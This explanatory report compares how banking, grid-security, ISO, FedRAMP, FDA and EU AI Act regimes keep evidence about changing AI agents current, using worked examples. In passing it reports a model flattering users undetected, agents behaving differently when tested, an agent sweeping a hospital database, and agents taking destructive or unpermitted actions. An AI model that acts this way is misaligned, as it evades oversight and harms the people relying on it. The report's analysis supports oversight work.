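Real changes don't arrive at random either, which can help a utility time its reviews. If a supplier updates an agent on the first of each month and the utility reviews it on the last day, each review is current for about a day. Moving the review to the second would keep it current for nearly the whole month. The formula also assumes that nobody returns to an older version and that a review is instant and complete, whereas real audits take time and look at samples. The formula measures only how long the evidence matches the running system, and an unreviewed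 version may still work well.

### Bank models

American regulators have asked banks to review their models regularly since at least 2011. That year the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The guidance asked for a review of each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", according to *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*, a page by the software vendor ContrarianAI. The review could conclude that the earlier validation was still good enough, so banks did not have to repeat every test each year. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models annually.

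The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no fixed interval for validation. Instead, the timing depends on several factors, including a model's purpose and how often and how extensively it changes. This approach is close to the one the calculation supports. But the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI, which include some of the systems that change most, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

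The exclusion divides a bank's software in an odd way. The guidance covers a conventional model that scores loan applicants, but not an agent that reads the score and lowers a customer's credit limit. The score itself presumably remains covered. Even without the exclusion, many agents would fit the guidance badly, because it was written for predictive tools and defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates.

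Banks still have to manage their agents. A footnote to the guidance states that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance is unenforceable and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that regulators left it out because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework, not because banks needn't govern it. The footnote supports the second reading, but banks still have no agreed test for an agent. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according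 to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

A bank's validation is evidence that a model performs as expected for a particular use, within known limits. This is closer than most security certificates to what an agent's owner wants to know. Banks also have experience with models they can't inspect, since vendors may withhold the code and data. The regulators advise them to compare such a model's output with what happened. A bank can do this for a loan score once it sees who defaults. For an agent, somebody has to decide what the right action would have been, which is often harder.

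### Security standards for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for computers that could affect the high-voltage grid. Unlike the bank guidance, these are mandatory, and utilities that break them can be fined. *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, lists how often utilities must repeat various tasks. They must check for changes to a system's configuration every 35 days and assess its vulnerabilities every 15 months. They must test their recovery plans in a realistic exercise every 36 months, unless they have had to carry out an actual recovery.

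The 35-day check applies to the most important systems. The utility compares each one with a baseline, a record of its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must document and investigate any unauthorised change. It must also authorise changes to the baseline and check that they don't weaken certain security controls, so some of the work is done when a system changes rather than on a fixed schedule. NERC has since written a newer version of the standard, *CIP-010-5*.

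This works well for a controller whose software sits on the utility's own machines, but for an agent, the baseline could miss the most important change. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it without altering any software, port or patch at the utility. The baseline also wouldn't show a new note in the agent's memory, and it would show a new line in the agent's instructions only if the utility had chosen to treat the instructions as part of the software.

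NERC's access reviews have a similar weakness. Each quarter a utility confirms that every individual with electronic access is authorised, and every 15 months it confirms that accounts have only the privileges they need. An agent is not an individual, so the quarterly check may miss it. If an administrator gave an agent's account too much access the day after the 15-month review, the mistake might last until the next one. The Five Eyes agencies want credentials to expire when a task ends, which would make a forgotten permission much less dangerous.

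A utility that complies with these standards has carried out the required procedures on the covered systems and can produce records to show it. Its compliance is not evidence that the software makes good decisions. The standards apply only to systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they may not cover an agent that drafts work orders in an office.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

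ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the way an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. An organisation can ask an independent certification body to audit it against the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

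An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that auditors found a working management system within a stated scope. It doesn't certify an AI product or a particular version of one. Suppose a hospital wants an agent that books follow-up appointments, and the supplier holds this certificate. The scope might cover the supplier's older scheduling software but not the new agent. Even if it includes the agent, the auditors may have looked at how the company approves releases without examining the release the hospital will use.

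The standard requires organisations to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and repeat risk assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. A supplier that follows this conscientiously would reassess its agent whenever it replaced the model. But in practice the organisation decides what counts as significant, and an auditor who samples a few changes may miss the one that mattered to the hospital.

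### FedRAMP and automated evidence

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Its older route, Rev5, relies on yearly assessments and written security plans, which are often hundreds of pages long. In proposing rules for a replacement, FedRAMP argued that changing a system and then waiting for a future audit takes too long and costs too much. Under the replacement, called 20x, which began in 2025, FedRAMP asks providers to test their security automatically and supply the results.

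FedRAMP is phasing in its consolidated rules, which took effect in July 2026 and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, so agencies will be using services certified under both routes for some time.

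FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires a yearly assessment for every certification except those in Class A, the lightest class, whichever route the provider takes. Under 20x, the assessment must cover every "Key Security Indicator", the security measures that FedRAMP tracks. Under Rev5, it needs to cover only a core set of controls, and assessors must assess the rest within three years. The core set covers matters such as user accounts and configuration settings but leaves out the main control on approving configuration changes, so an assessor might examine that control only once in three years, although FedRAMP recommends covering all the controls every time.

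FedRAMP wants assessors to verify and validate each security measure. Verification shows that the measure exists, for example that a firewall has a rule against certain traffic. Validation shows that it works, for example that the firewall blocks that traffic. The same distinction would be useful for agents. The water utility could verify that a rule forbids its agent to change pump speeds, then validate the rule by having the agent's account try to change one.

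The automated checks take place between the yearly assessments. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to repeat them at least every seven days at one level of security and every three days at another. Checks that machines can't do, such as whether staff follow a procedure, were due every three months. Providers had to treat both a failed check and a breakdown in the checking itself as vulnerabilities. Part of the independent assessor's job was to test whether the checks worked, without relying on screenshots, which show a setting only at the moment they were taken.

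FedRAMP also has a separate process for changes. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider decides whether a change is significant and, if so, which of four types it is. Routine recurring, adaptive and transformative changes each have their own rules. The fourth type, a move to another certification class, needs a new assessment. FedRAMP insists in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that the process still requires strict change management.

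The provider decides whether a change is adaptive or transformative, and replacing an agent's model could be hard to classify. The service might keep the same servers, accounts and network rules, so an engineer could reasonably call the change adaptive, but a customer whose agent behaved differently afterwards might well call it transformative.

A FedRAMP certification is evidence that a cloud service has been through this process. FedRAMP stopped calling it an "authorization" partly because many people took that word to mean the whole government had accepted the service's risks. Each agency still has to decide whether the service suits its own use. For an AI agent, that includes judging whether the agent does its job well, because a secure cloud service can still host an agent that picks the wrong pump.

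### The intervals compared

The calculation gives a rough idea of what the various intervals would mean for a system with one material change a month.

| Regime | What someone checks | Interval | Share of time the check is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance, 2011 | Each model | 1 year | 8% |
| Bank guidance, 2026 | Each covered model | None fixed | Depends on the bank |
| NERC | Configuration against a baseline | 35 days | 59% |
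| NERC | Account privileges; vulnerabilities | 15 months | 7% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | 1 year | 8% |
| FedRAMP | Independent assessment | 1 year | 8% |
| FedRAMP 20x pilot | Automated security checks | 7 or 3 days | 89% or 95% |
| FedRAMP 20x pilot | Checks that machines can't do | 3 months | 32% |

The percentages apply only to what each check examines. A provider could have current evidence about its firewall for 95 per cent of the year and none about its agent's decisions. A management system also changes more slowly than a model, so the 8 per cent for ISO/IEC 42001 is unfairly low if the certificate is read as describing the organisation.

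### What a certificate can still be good for

Supporters of ISO certification could reasonably object that its auditors never claimed to examine a particular version. A good process may be more useful than a test of an old version, provided the process includes prompt retesting. If a supplier reassessed its agent two days after every change, customers would have current evidence about 94 per cent of the time, and an auditor could confirm once a year that the supplier was still doing so.

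Buyers often use certificates as evidence about products. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) calls this the "static guardrail problem", in which people assume that a system certified as responsible will keep behaving as it should. The hospital can't learn from a certificate alone how soon its supplier retests or whether the supplier considers a new model significant. It can ask for this information in its contract, along with notice of model changes, test results for each new version and the right to keep the old one for a while. A small clinic may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms.

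Lovejoy wants governance to move from periodic compliance to continuous assurance, but she also thinks certification before deployment would be more economical than continuous regulatory approval of every use of AI. These positions are compatible if regulators certify a system once and operators then monitor it themselves. Kyndryl sells tools for both jobs, so it would benefit from this arrangement, but the division of work is sensible because a regulator could not keep up with every new instruction at every water company.

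### The cost of constant retesting

Frequent checks can waste a lot of money. Tom Alrich, in *What should a NERC CIP vulnerability management requirement look like?*, argues that another of NERC's 35-day rules is hugely expensive for the security it provides. The rule requires a utility to check every 35 days for new security patches for each version of each software and firmware product inside its protected network. The work grows with the number of products, regardless of how much the patches matter.

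Agents could create the same problem. If a full assessment took five working days, an agent that changed 12 times a year would need 60 days of assessment, and 20 such agents would need about five full-time assessors. Utilities are unlikely to pay for that when a change may be as small as an edited sentence.

Matching the test to the change would take less work. After any edit, software could run the agent through a fixed set of jobs on a copy of the maintenance system and compare its proposed work orders with those of the previous version. A new tool or permission would also need a security check, and a new model would need a larger set of jobs and an engineer to review the differences. A full assessment would be necessary only for the largest changes, or when the smaller tests gave odd results. FedRAMP sorts changes on the same principle, and bank regulators similarly advise spending more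 effort on models that matter more.

The utility should run these tests before a change takes effect wherever it can. Two days is a long time to leave an untested agent in charge of anything important, given that PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The utility can hold back new tools, instructions and permissions until it has tested them, and it can do the same with a new model if the supplier lets it stay on the old one. Someone still has to decide which changes are small and which are large. The Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree on some changes in advance, and the EU AI Act has a legal test for when a change requires a new assessment.

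### What continuous monitoring misses

The continuous monitoring that organisations already have often covers very little. FedRAMP found that most people involved in its programme had come to treat the term as another name for vulnerability scans, and it now calls its broader requirements "ongoing certification". A vulnerability scan looks for known weaknesses in software, so it won't detect that a new model is more likely than the old one to take pumps out of service.

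Khan, Joyce and Habiba propose monitoring the agent while it works. Their framework would record the agent's goals, plans and intended tool calls, and a rules engine would compare these with approved policies. In their example, a hospital agent assigned to summarise one patient's record starts sending repeated queries across the whole database. The monitor stops it and requests a review. This approach would also catch some problems that a service like NIST's policy service could miss because it judges each call separately. But it depends on a clear statement of what the agent is supposed to do, which is hardest to write for the open-ended jobs that organisations most want to give agents.

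Monitoring also finds only what somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic know far more about testing language models than a water utility does, but their tests have still missed problems. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, the results of its standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Anthropic reported that its evaluations hadn't picked up the poorer answers users were complaining about in the summer of 2025.

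The water utility might track how many work orders its agent files, how many the supervisor rejects and how often a permission rule blocks a request. Suppose a new model proposes the same number of orders as the old one but checks less often whether another pump is already out of service. All three numbers could stay the same until two pumps at one station were out on the same morning. A test job in which Pump 2 was already out would catch this, and an engineer who knew the station could write it in a few minutes. But she would have to add new jobs as the station changed, and the agent may behave differently when it is being tested, as the Five Eyes agencies warn. Staff would still need to compare a sample of the agent's real work orders with what was happening at the pumps.

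## The FDA's method of approving changes in advance

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its AI model every few months might have to apply each time. To get some changes approved in advance, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the agency authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

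The water utility had to decide for itself which changes to its maintenance agent needed a full assessment. Under a plan, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on this before an update is ready for release.

### The law and the guidance

Congress created these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers two routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective. Many lower-risk devices need only clearance, for which the company must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" device already on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device generally requires a supplement to the original application. Under section 515C, codified at *§ 360e–4*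 of the U.S. Code, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no supplement for an approved device and no new notification for a cleared one. The FDA also accepts plans through a third route, De Novo, for new types of device with no predicate.

By law, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't launch a weak model and promise to fix it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A version updated under a plan can't serve as a predicate until the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, a new device could reach the market by comparison with software that the FDA had never reviewed in that form.

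Section 515C applies to all types of device. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which came out on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It replaced the 2024 edition of the same title, which was also final. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, decision flowchart and six example scenarios that the 2024 edition contained.

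Other regulators are also adopting the practice of approving changes in advance. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published its own guidance on change control plans for software, and the EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities.

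The FDA's guidance is only advice, and companies may propose another approach. But if a company departs from an authorised plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists specific changes that the company can test, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short. A company might plan to retrain on more data of the same kind, accept images from more machines, or improve results for a group of patients whose data were scarce. The company should state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

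The list doesn't have to name particular products. In one of the FDA's scenarios, a company has tested its skin-lesion software with a single camera. Its plan lets it add any phone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, provided the software still performs well enough. The company can add two new smartphones without asking the FDA again. A heat-sensing camera would need a new submission because the plan doesn't mention that technology. A version for patients to use themselves would also need one.

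The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four components.

| Component | What the company sets out |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data come from, who decides the right answer for each case, and how the company keeps test data away from the developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, the statistical tests and the results the model must reach |
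| Update procedure | How the company installs the update, informs users, monitors results and, if necessary, returns to an earlier version |

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. For example, retraining a model for one X-ray machine might make it less accurate on another. The company has to explain how its tests would detect such a loss of accuracy.

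### A chest X-ray example

Another FDA scenario concerns software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube that ends in the lung can do serious harm, so the software moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. It is a predictive tool, since the radiologist still reads the image. The FDA represents the software's performance with letters instead of numbers, so all the numbers below are invented.

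The plan allows the company to retrain the model for new X-ray machines. For each machine, the company must collect 2,000 test images from hospitals that supplied no training images. Three radiologists independently examine each image and find 500 misplaced tubes and 1,500 correctly placed ones. The plan requires the model to flag at least 90 per cent of the misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and to leave at least 85 per cent of the correctly placed tubes unflagged (its specificity).

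A result slightly above the floor could be luck, so the plan also requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to be above it. If the model gets a share p of n images right, a common approximation for that lower end is:

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On machine A, the retrained model flags 470 of the 500 misplaced tubes, a sensitivity of 94.0 per cent, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 91.9. It does not flag 1,335 of the 1,500 correctly placed tubes, a specificity of 89.0 per cent, with the lower end at 87.4. Both lower ends are above their floors, so the company can release the update. It changes the labelling, tells the hospitals and files the evidence in its own records.

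On machine B, the model flags 458 misplaced tubes. Its sensitivity of 91.6 per cent is above the floor, but the lower end of the confidence interval is below it, at 89.2 per cent, so the update fails. The FDA wants plans to state that the company will record such a failure and not release the change. The same sensitivity would have narrowly passed with 1,200 misplaced tubes in the test set, but the company can't enlarge the test set after seeing the result unless its plan allows for that.

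The company then uses the same images to train the model to find a collapsed lung as well. In the FDA's scenario, this new function is as accurate as the original one, but it still needs a new submission because it wasn't in the plan. Changing the method set out in the plan can also make a new submission necessary. If only one radiologist had been available to label the images for machine A, the update would probably have needed a new submission, however good the results. The FDA reaches that conclusion about ventilator software whose maker had to change how it established the right answers.

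| Update | In the plan? | Result | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Yes | Above both floors | Release it |
| Machine B | Yes | Sensitivity too uncertain | Keep the old version |
| Collapsed-lung detection | No | As accurate as the original function | Apply to the FDA |
| Machine A, labelled by one radiologist | Change yes, method no | Above both floors | Probably apply to the FDA |

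### How a weak plan could let a bad update through

The protection depends on the details of the tests. Suppose the plan let the company test the model on a mix of images from old and new machines. The test set might have 460 misplaced tubes from old machines, of which the model flags 437, and 40 from new machines, of which it flags 30. Its overall sensitivity would be 93.4 per cent, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 91.2, so it would pass despite missing one in four misplaced tubes on new machines. The FDA's scenario would prevent this because the software has to perform as well on new machines as on old ones.

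Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If a company tested ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three. Versions tested on the same images would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but developers can also learn the peculiarities of a test set they reuse. The FDA asks companies how they will guard against this.

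Performance could also slip a little at a time. If each update were allowed to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the version before it, five updates could lower a model's sensitivity from 94 per cent to 84. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous one.

### Oversight after approval

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company runs the tests and decides whether the model passed. It must keep the evidence but doesn't have to send it to the FDA before releasing an update. If the company later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made. The FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were good enough. This saves both sides a lot of work, but it means a mistake in applying the plan could reach patients before anyone outside the company has a chance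 to notice it.

Hospitals can more easily notice problems if they know what has changed. The FDA recommends that companies use the labelling to disclose the plan and, after an update, to describe the device's current performance and the data behind the change. A public summary should cover the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements, but companies may leave out trade secrets. A hospital might learn, for example, that the X-ray software has to reach 90 per cent sensitivity without learning how the company chose its test images.

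The FDA also suggests asking whether users at the hospital can read the new labelling before an update, whether they can refuse the update, and whether anyone will tell a patient whose result would have been different under the new version. A company that answers these questions in its plan would give hospitals much of what they might otherwise have to negotiate in a contract.

### Generative and agentic devices

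The FDA tailored its guidance on plans to machine learning because most of the applications it had reviewed that included plans involved that technology. Devices based on generative AI are harder to describe in advance because they may accept almost any question and can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper covers agentic systems and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many device makers get from a supplier. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has since said that the goal is formal guidance, according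 to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scheme with two axes that treats a device's independence as a risk in its own right. The first axis runs from purely informational outputs to fully autonomous action, and the second from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. A health risk score would be near the low end of the first axis, and software that prescribed medicine by itself would be at the top.

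In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment.

Nobody can test every question that a generative device might receive, so the FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. The device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The company would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, perhaps by running it on past patients' data or alongside normal care without letting it influence treatment. Riskier devices might need a full clinical study.

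This is a sensible way to examine a device with open-ended uses, but the comparison with doctors is weakest when the device changes. Unlike a doctor, a device may be running a different model a few months after it passes an exam. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) lists a supplier's updates after release among the difficulties with these products. The device maker may also know little about the supplier's training data, which makes an error harder to trace.

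The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices before they are sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Some of this seems unavoidable if testing can't cover every use, but patients would bear the extra uncertainty.

In 2026 the FDA gave "Breakthrough" status, which can speed up development and review, to at least two generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays. The status doesn't mean that the FDA has cleared or approved either tool. A doctor reviews each draft, so neither tool acts alone.

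### Could a plan cover an agent?

Suppose the X-ray company adds an agent to its software. When the model flags a misplaced tube, the agent opens the patient's record, suspends the feeding order and messages the nurse. The FDA would probably regard the agent as part of a medical device because it affects treatment. An agent that only booked appointments would probably be outside the FDA's authority, since the law excludes software for administrative support.

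A plan could cover some changes to this agent. As before, it could cover retraining the X-ray model for another machine. The company could also list a new tool, such as one that requests a repeat X-ray, and describe the tests the agent must pass before using it. The FDA accepts plans for changes that software makes by itself, and suggests that companies set boundaries for them. Boundaries might also work for the agent's memory. For example, the plan could allow notes about how a ward prefers to receive messages but forbid notes about when to ignore a flag.

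Replacing the supplier's model is much harder to plan for. The company can predict that it will happen, but can't describe how the new model will differ. In the skin-lesion scenario, a minimum specification for cameras is enough because engineers know which properties of a camera affect the image. Engineers have no comparable specification for predicting how a language model will behave in a hospital's records. The company would also struggle with the retraining part of the protocol, because the supplier does the training and may not explain it.

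A new model may also bring abilities that nobody planned for. In another FDA scenario, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict this. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise the prediction, but doctors can keep using the software as a detector in the meantime. An agent, however, might start using a new ability as soon as it has one, if its permissions allow it. If a more capable model could work out how to restart a feeding order through a general-purpose tool, the company would need to find this in testing or block it by restricting the agent's permissions.

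Testing is also harder because an agent takes several steps. If it chooses among five tools at each of six steps, it has 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences, before counting differences in what it writes in each request. The company can measure outcomes instead, such as how often the agent suspends the wrong patient's order. To be 95 per cent confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 jobs, it would need about 3,000 test jobs without that error. Software could run these on simulated records, perhaps overnight. But the result would apply only to jobs like those in the test, and someone would have to decide the right action for each one, which is easy when the tube is clearly in the lung but harder when a surgeon has already replaced the tube and the record doesn't show it yet.

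When its update failed on machine B, the X-ray company could keep the old version at no risk to patients. A company that relies on a supplier's model can do this only until the supplier retires the old model. If the replacement failed its tests, the company might have to switch the agent off or apply to the FDA in a hurry.

These obstacles are smallest for an agent with one job, a few fixed tools and a model version that the company controls. Its plan could be quite similar to the one for the X-ray model. For a general assistant that can work across a hospital's systems, the list of possible changes would be either too long to test or too vague to be useful. The FDA might still authorise the assistant for a narrower use, but the hospital would then have to limit it to that use.

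A plan covers the manufacturer's changes, but the hospital can also make its own. An administrator might let the agent edit medication orders because a ward finds it useful, or leave its account active after the ward has stopped using it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes health systems with duplicated agents, unclear accountability and permissions that outlast their original purpose. It proposes a register that names an owner for every agent, and a retirement process that revokes an agent's credentials. In the paper's simulations, the full framework reduced incidents by 56 to 63 per cent compared with no governance, though most of the benefit disappeared if a hospital stopped halfway through adopting it. All the probabilities were assumed, so the percentages are not evidence of what a real hospital would achieve.

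## The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers some of the AI in electricity, water and other infrastructure, also lets companies plan some changes in advance, much as the FDA does for medical devices. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, such as a utility.

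### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Under point 2 of the Act's Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals and banks are not on this list, although other parts of the Act cover medical devices and credit scoring. The scholarly article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes AI applications in energy grids as high-risk, but under point 2 they are high-risk only if they are intended as safety components.

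Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people's health and safety. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that looks for intruders on a utility's network and blocks their accounts would therefore probably not count as a safety component, even though a mistaken block could lock an engineer out during an emergency.

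The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or automation, don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

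The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples of how it would apply the category.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of a likely outage |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a drinking water system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
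| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Managing trouble tickets; predicting network load |

Several of the exclusions depend partly on the system's inability to act. The outage predictor only sends a warning, and a person decides whether to switch loads. A robot that patrols a heating plant is also excluded because it can detect a fault but can't intervene. Connecting a predictive tool to an agent that acts on its output could therefore make the combination high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system when their joint purpose is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting the job between agents.

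The examples are not entirely consistent. The Service Desk also excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, which is very similar to its high-risk example. It excludes forecasts of grid imbalances too, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, though it concedes that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes systems whose failure would endanger people.

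Many of the agents that utilities might buy would fall outside the category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the draft guidelines exclude systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise. An agent that drafts work orders or answers questions about procedures fits that description. The utility's agent from the first section is harder to classify. It schedules maintenance, so its supplier could call it an optimisation tool. But it also overloaded a transformer, and a regulator could reply that its failure endangers property and perhaps people.

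### How the rule works

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after a system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A change planned in that assessment is therefore not a substantial modification.

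The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified, whether the provider intends to sell the modified version to others or the current deployer keeps using it. If a system continues to learn after its release, paragraph 4 says that changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

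CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, examines these provisions in detail. CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series. The paper points out that under the EU's general handbook on product rules, a new assessment doesn't require repeating tests on parts the change did not affect.

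Infrastructure systems normally go through this process without an outside examiner. The Act prescribes "internal control" for them, which means the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. The Omnibus lists the types of system for which governments can appoint independent assessors, and the only Annex III systems on that list are biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces.

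The provider of a grid system writes the plan for future changes, decides whether a later change falls within it, and carries out any new assessment. By contrast, the FDA reviews a medical device company's plan before the company uses it. European authorities can demand the documents and penalise a provider that gets any of this wrong, but they would probably check only after something drew their attention to the system.

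### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

No regulator approves an infrastructure system before its release, so the duties that apply afterwards matter more. High-risk systems must automatically record events, including those that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A utility that kept logs for only six months and reviewed its agent once a year would have lost half the year's logs by the time of the review.

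The Act also requires post-market monitoring. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse information about how the system performs throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, three months before the high-risk duties apply to infrastructure.

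CERRE's paper uses a hospital example to show how updating one AI system can affect another. One system estimates a patient's surgical risk, and another supplier's system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first supplier retrains its model under a plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the second supplier tested its alarm system with the old estimates, so the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. Two agents at a utility could affect each other in the same way.

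Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. The time runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

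The word "irreversible" could considerably narrow the range of incidents covered by the two-day deadline. If an agent's mistake cut off a town's electricity for six hours, the disruption would be serious but reversible. The provider might then have 15 days to report it, provided the incident qualified for another reason, such as serious harm to property. A burned-out transformer is more likely to trigger the two-day deadline, though a provider could argue that the utility can replace it.

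### Three changes to one grid agent

Suppose in January 2028 a supplier sells a new agent to the utility with the two 40-megawatt transformers. The agent predicts overloads with a forecasting model that the supplier trained. It then drafts switching orders with another company's language model to move load from one transformer to the other. A dispatcher reads each order and operates the switches. The supplier classes the agent as high-risk because its purpose is to prevent overloads.

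| Change | Substantial modification? | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the forecasting model as planned | No, fairly clearly | The supplier |
| The AI company replaces the language model, and the supplier adopts it | Disputed | The supplier |
| The utility lets the agent operate the switches | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it | The utility |

The first assessment might specify that the supplier will retrain the system every quarter on the utility's latest readings, and that each new version must predict at least 97 of 100 recorded overloads. As with an FDA plan, the assessment would cover only versions that pass.

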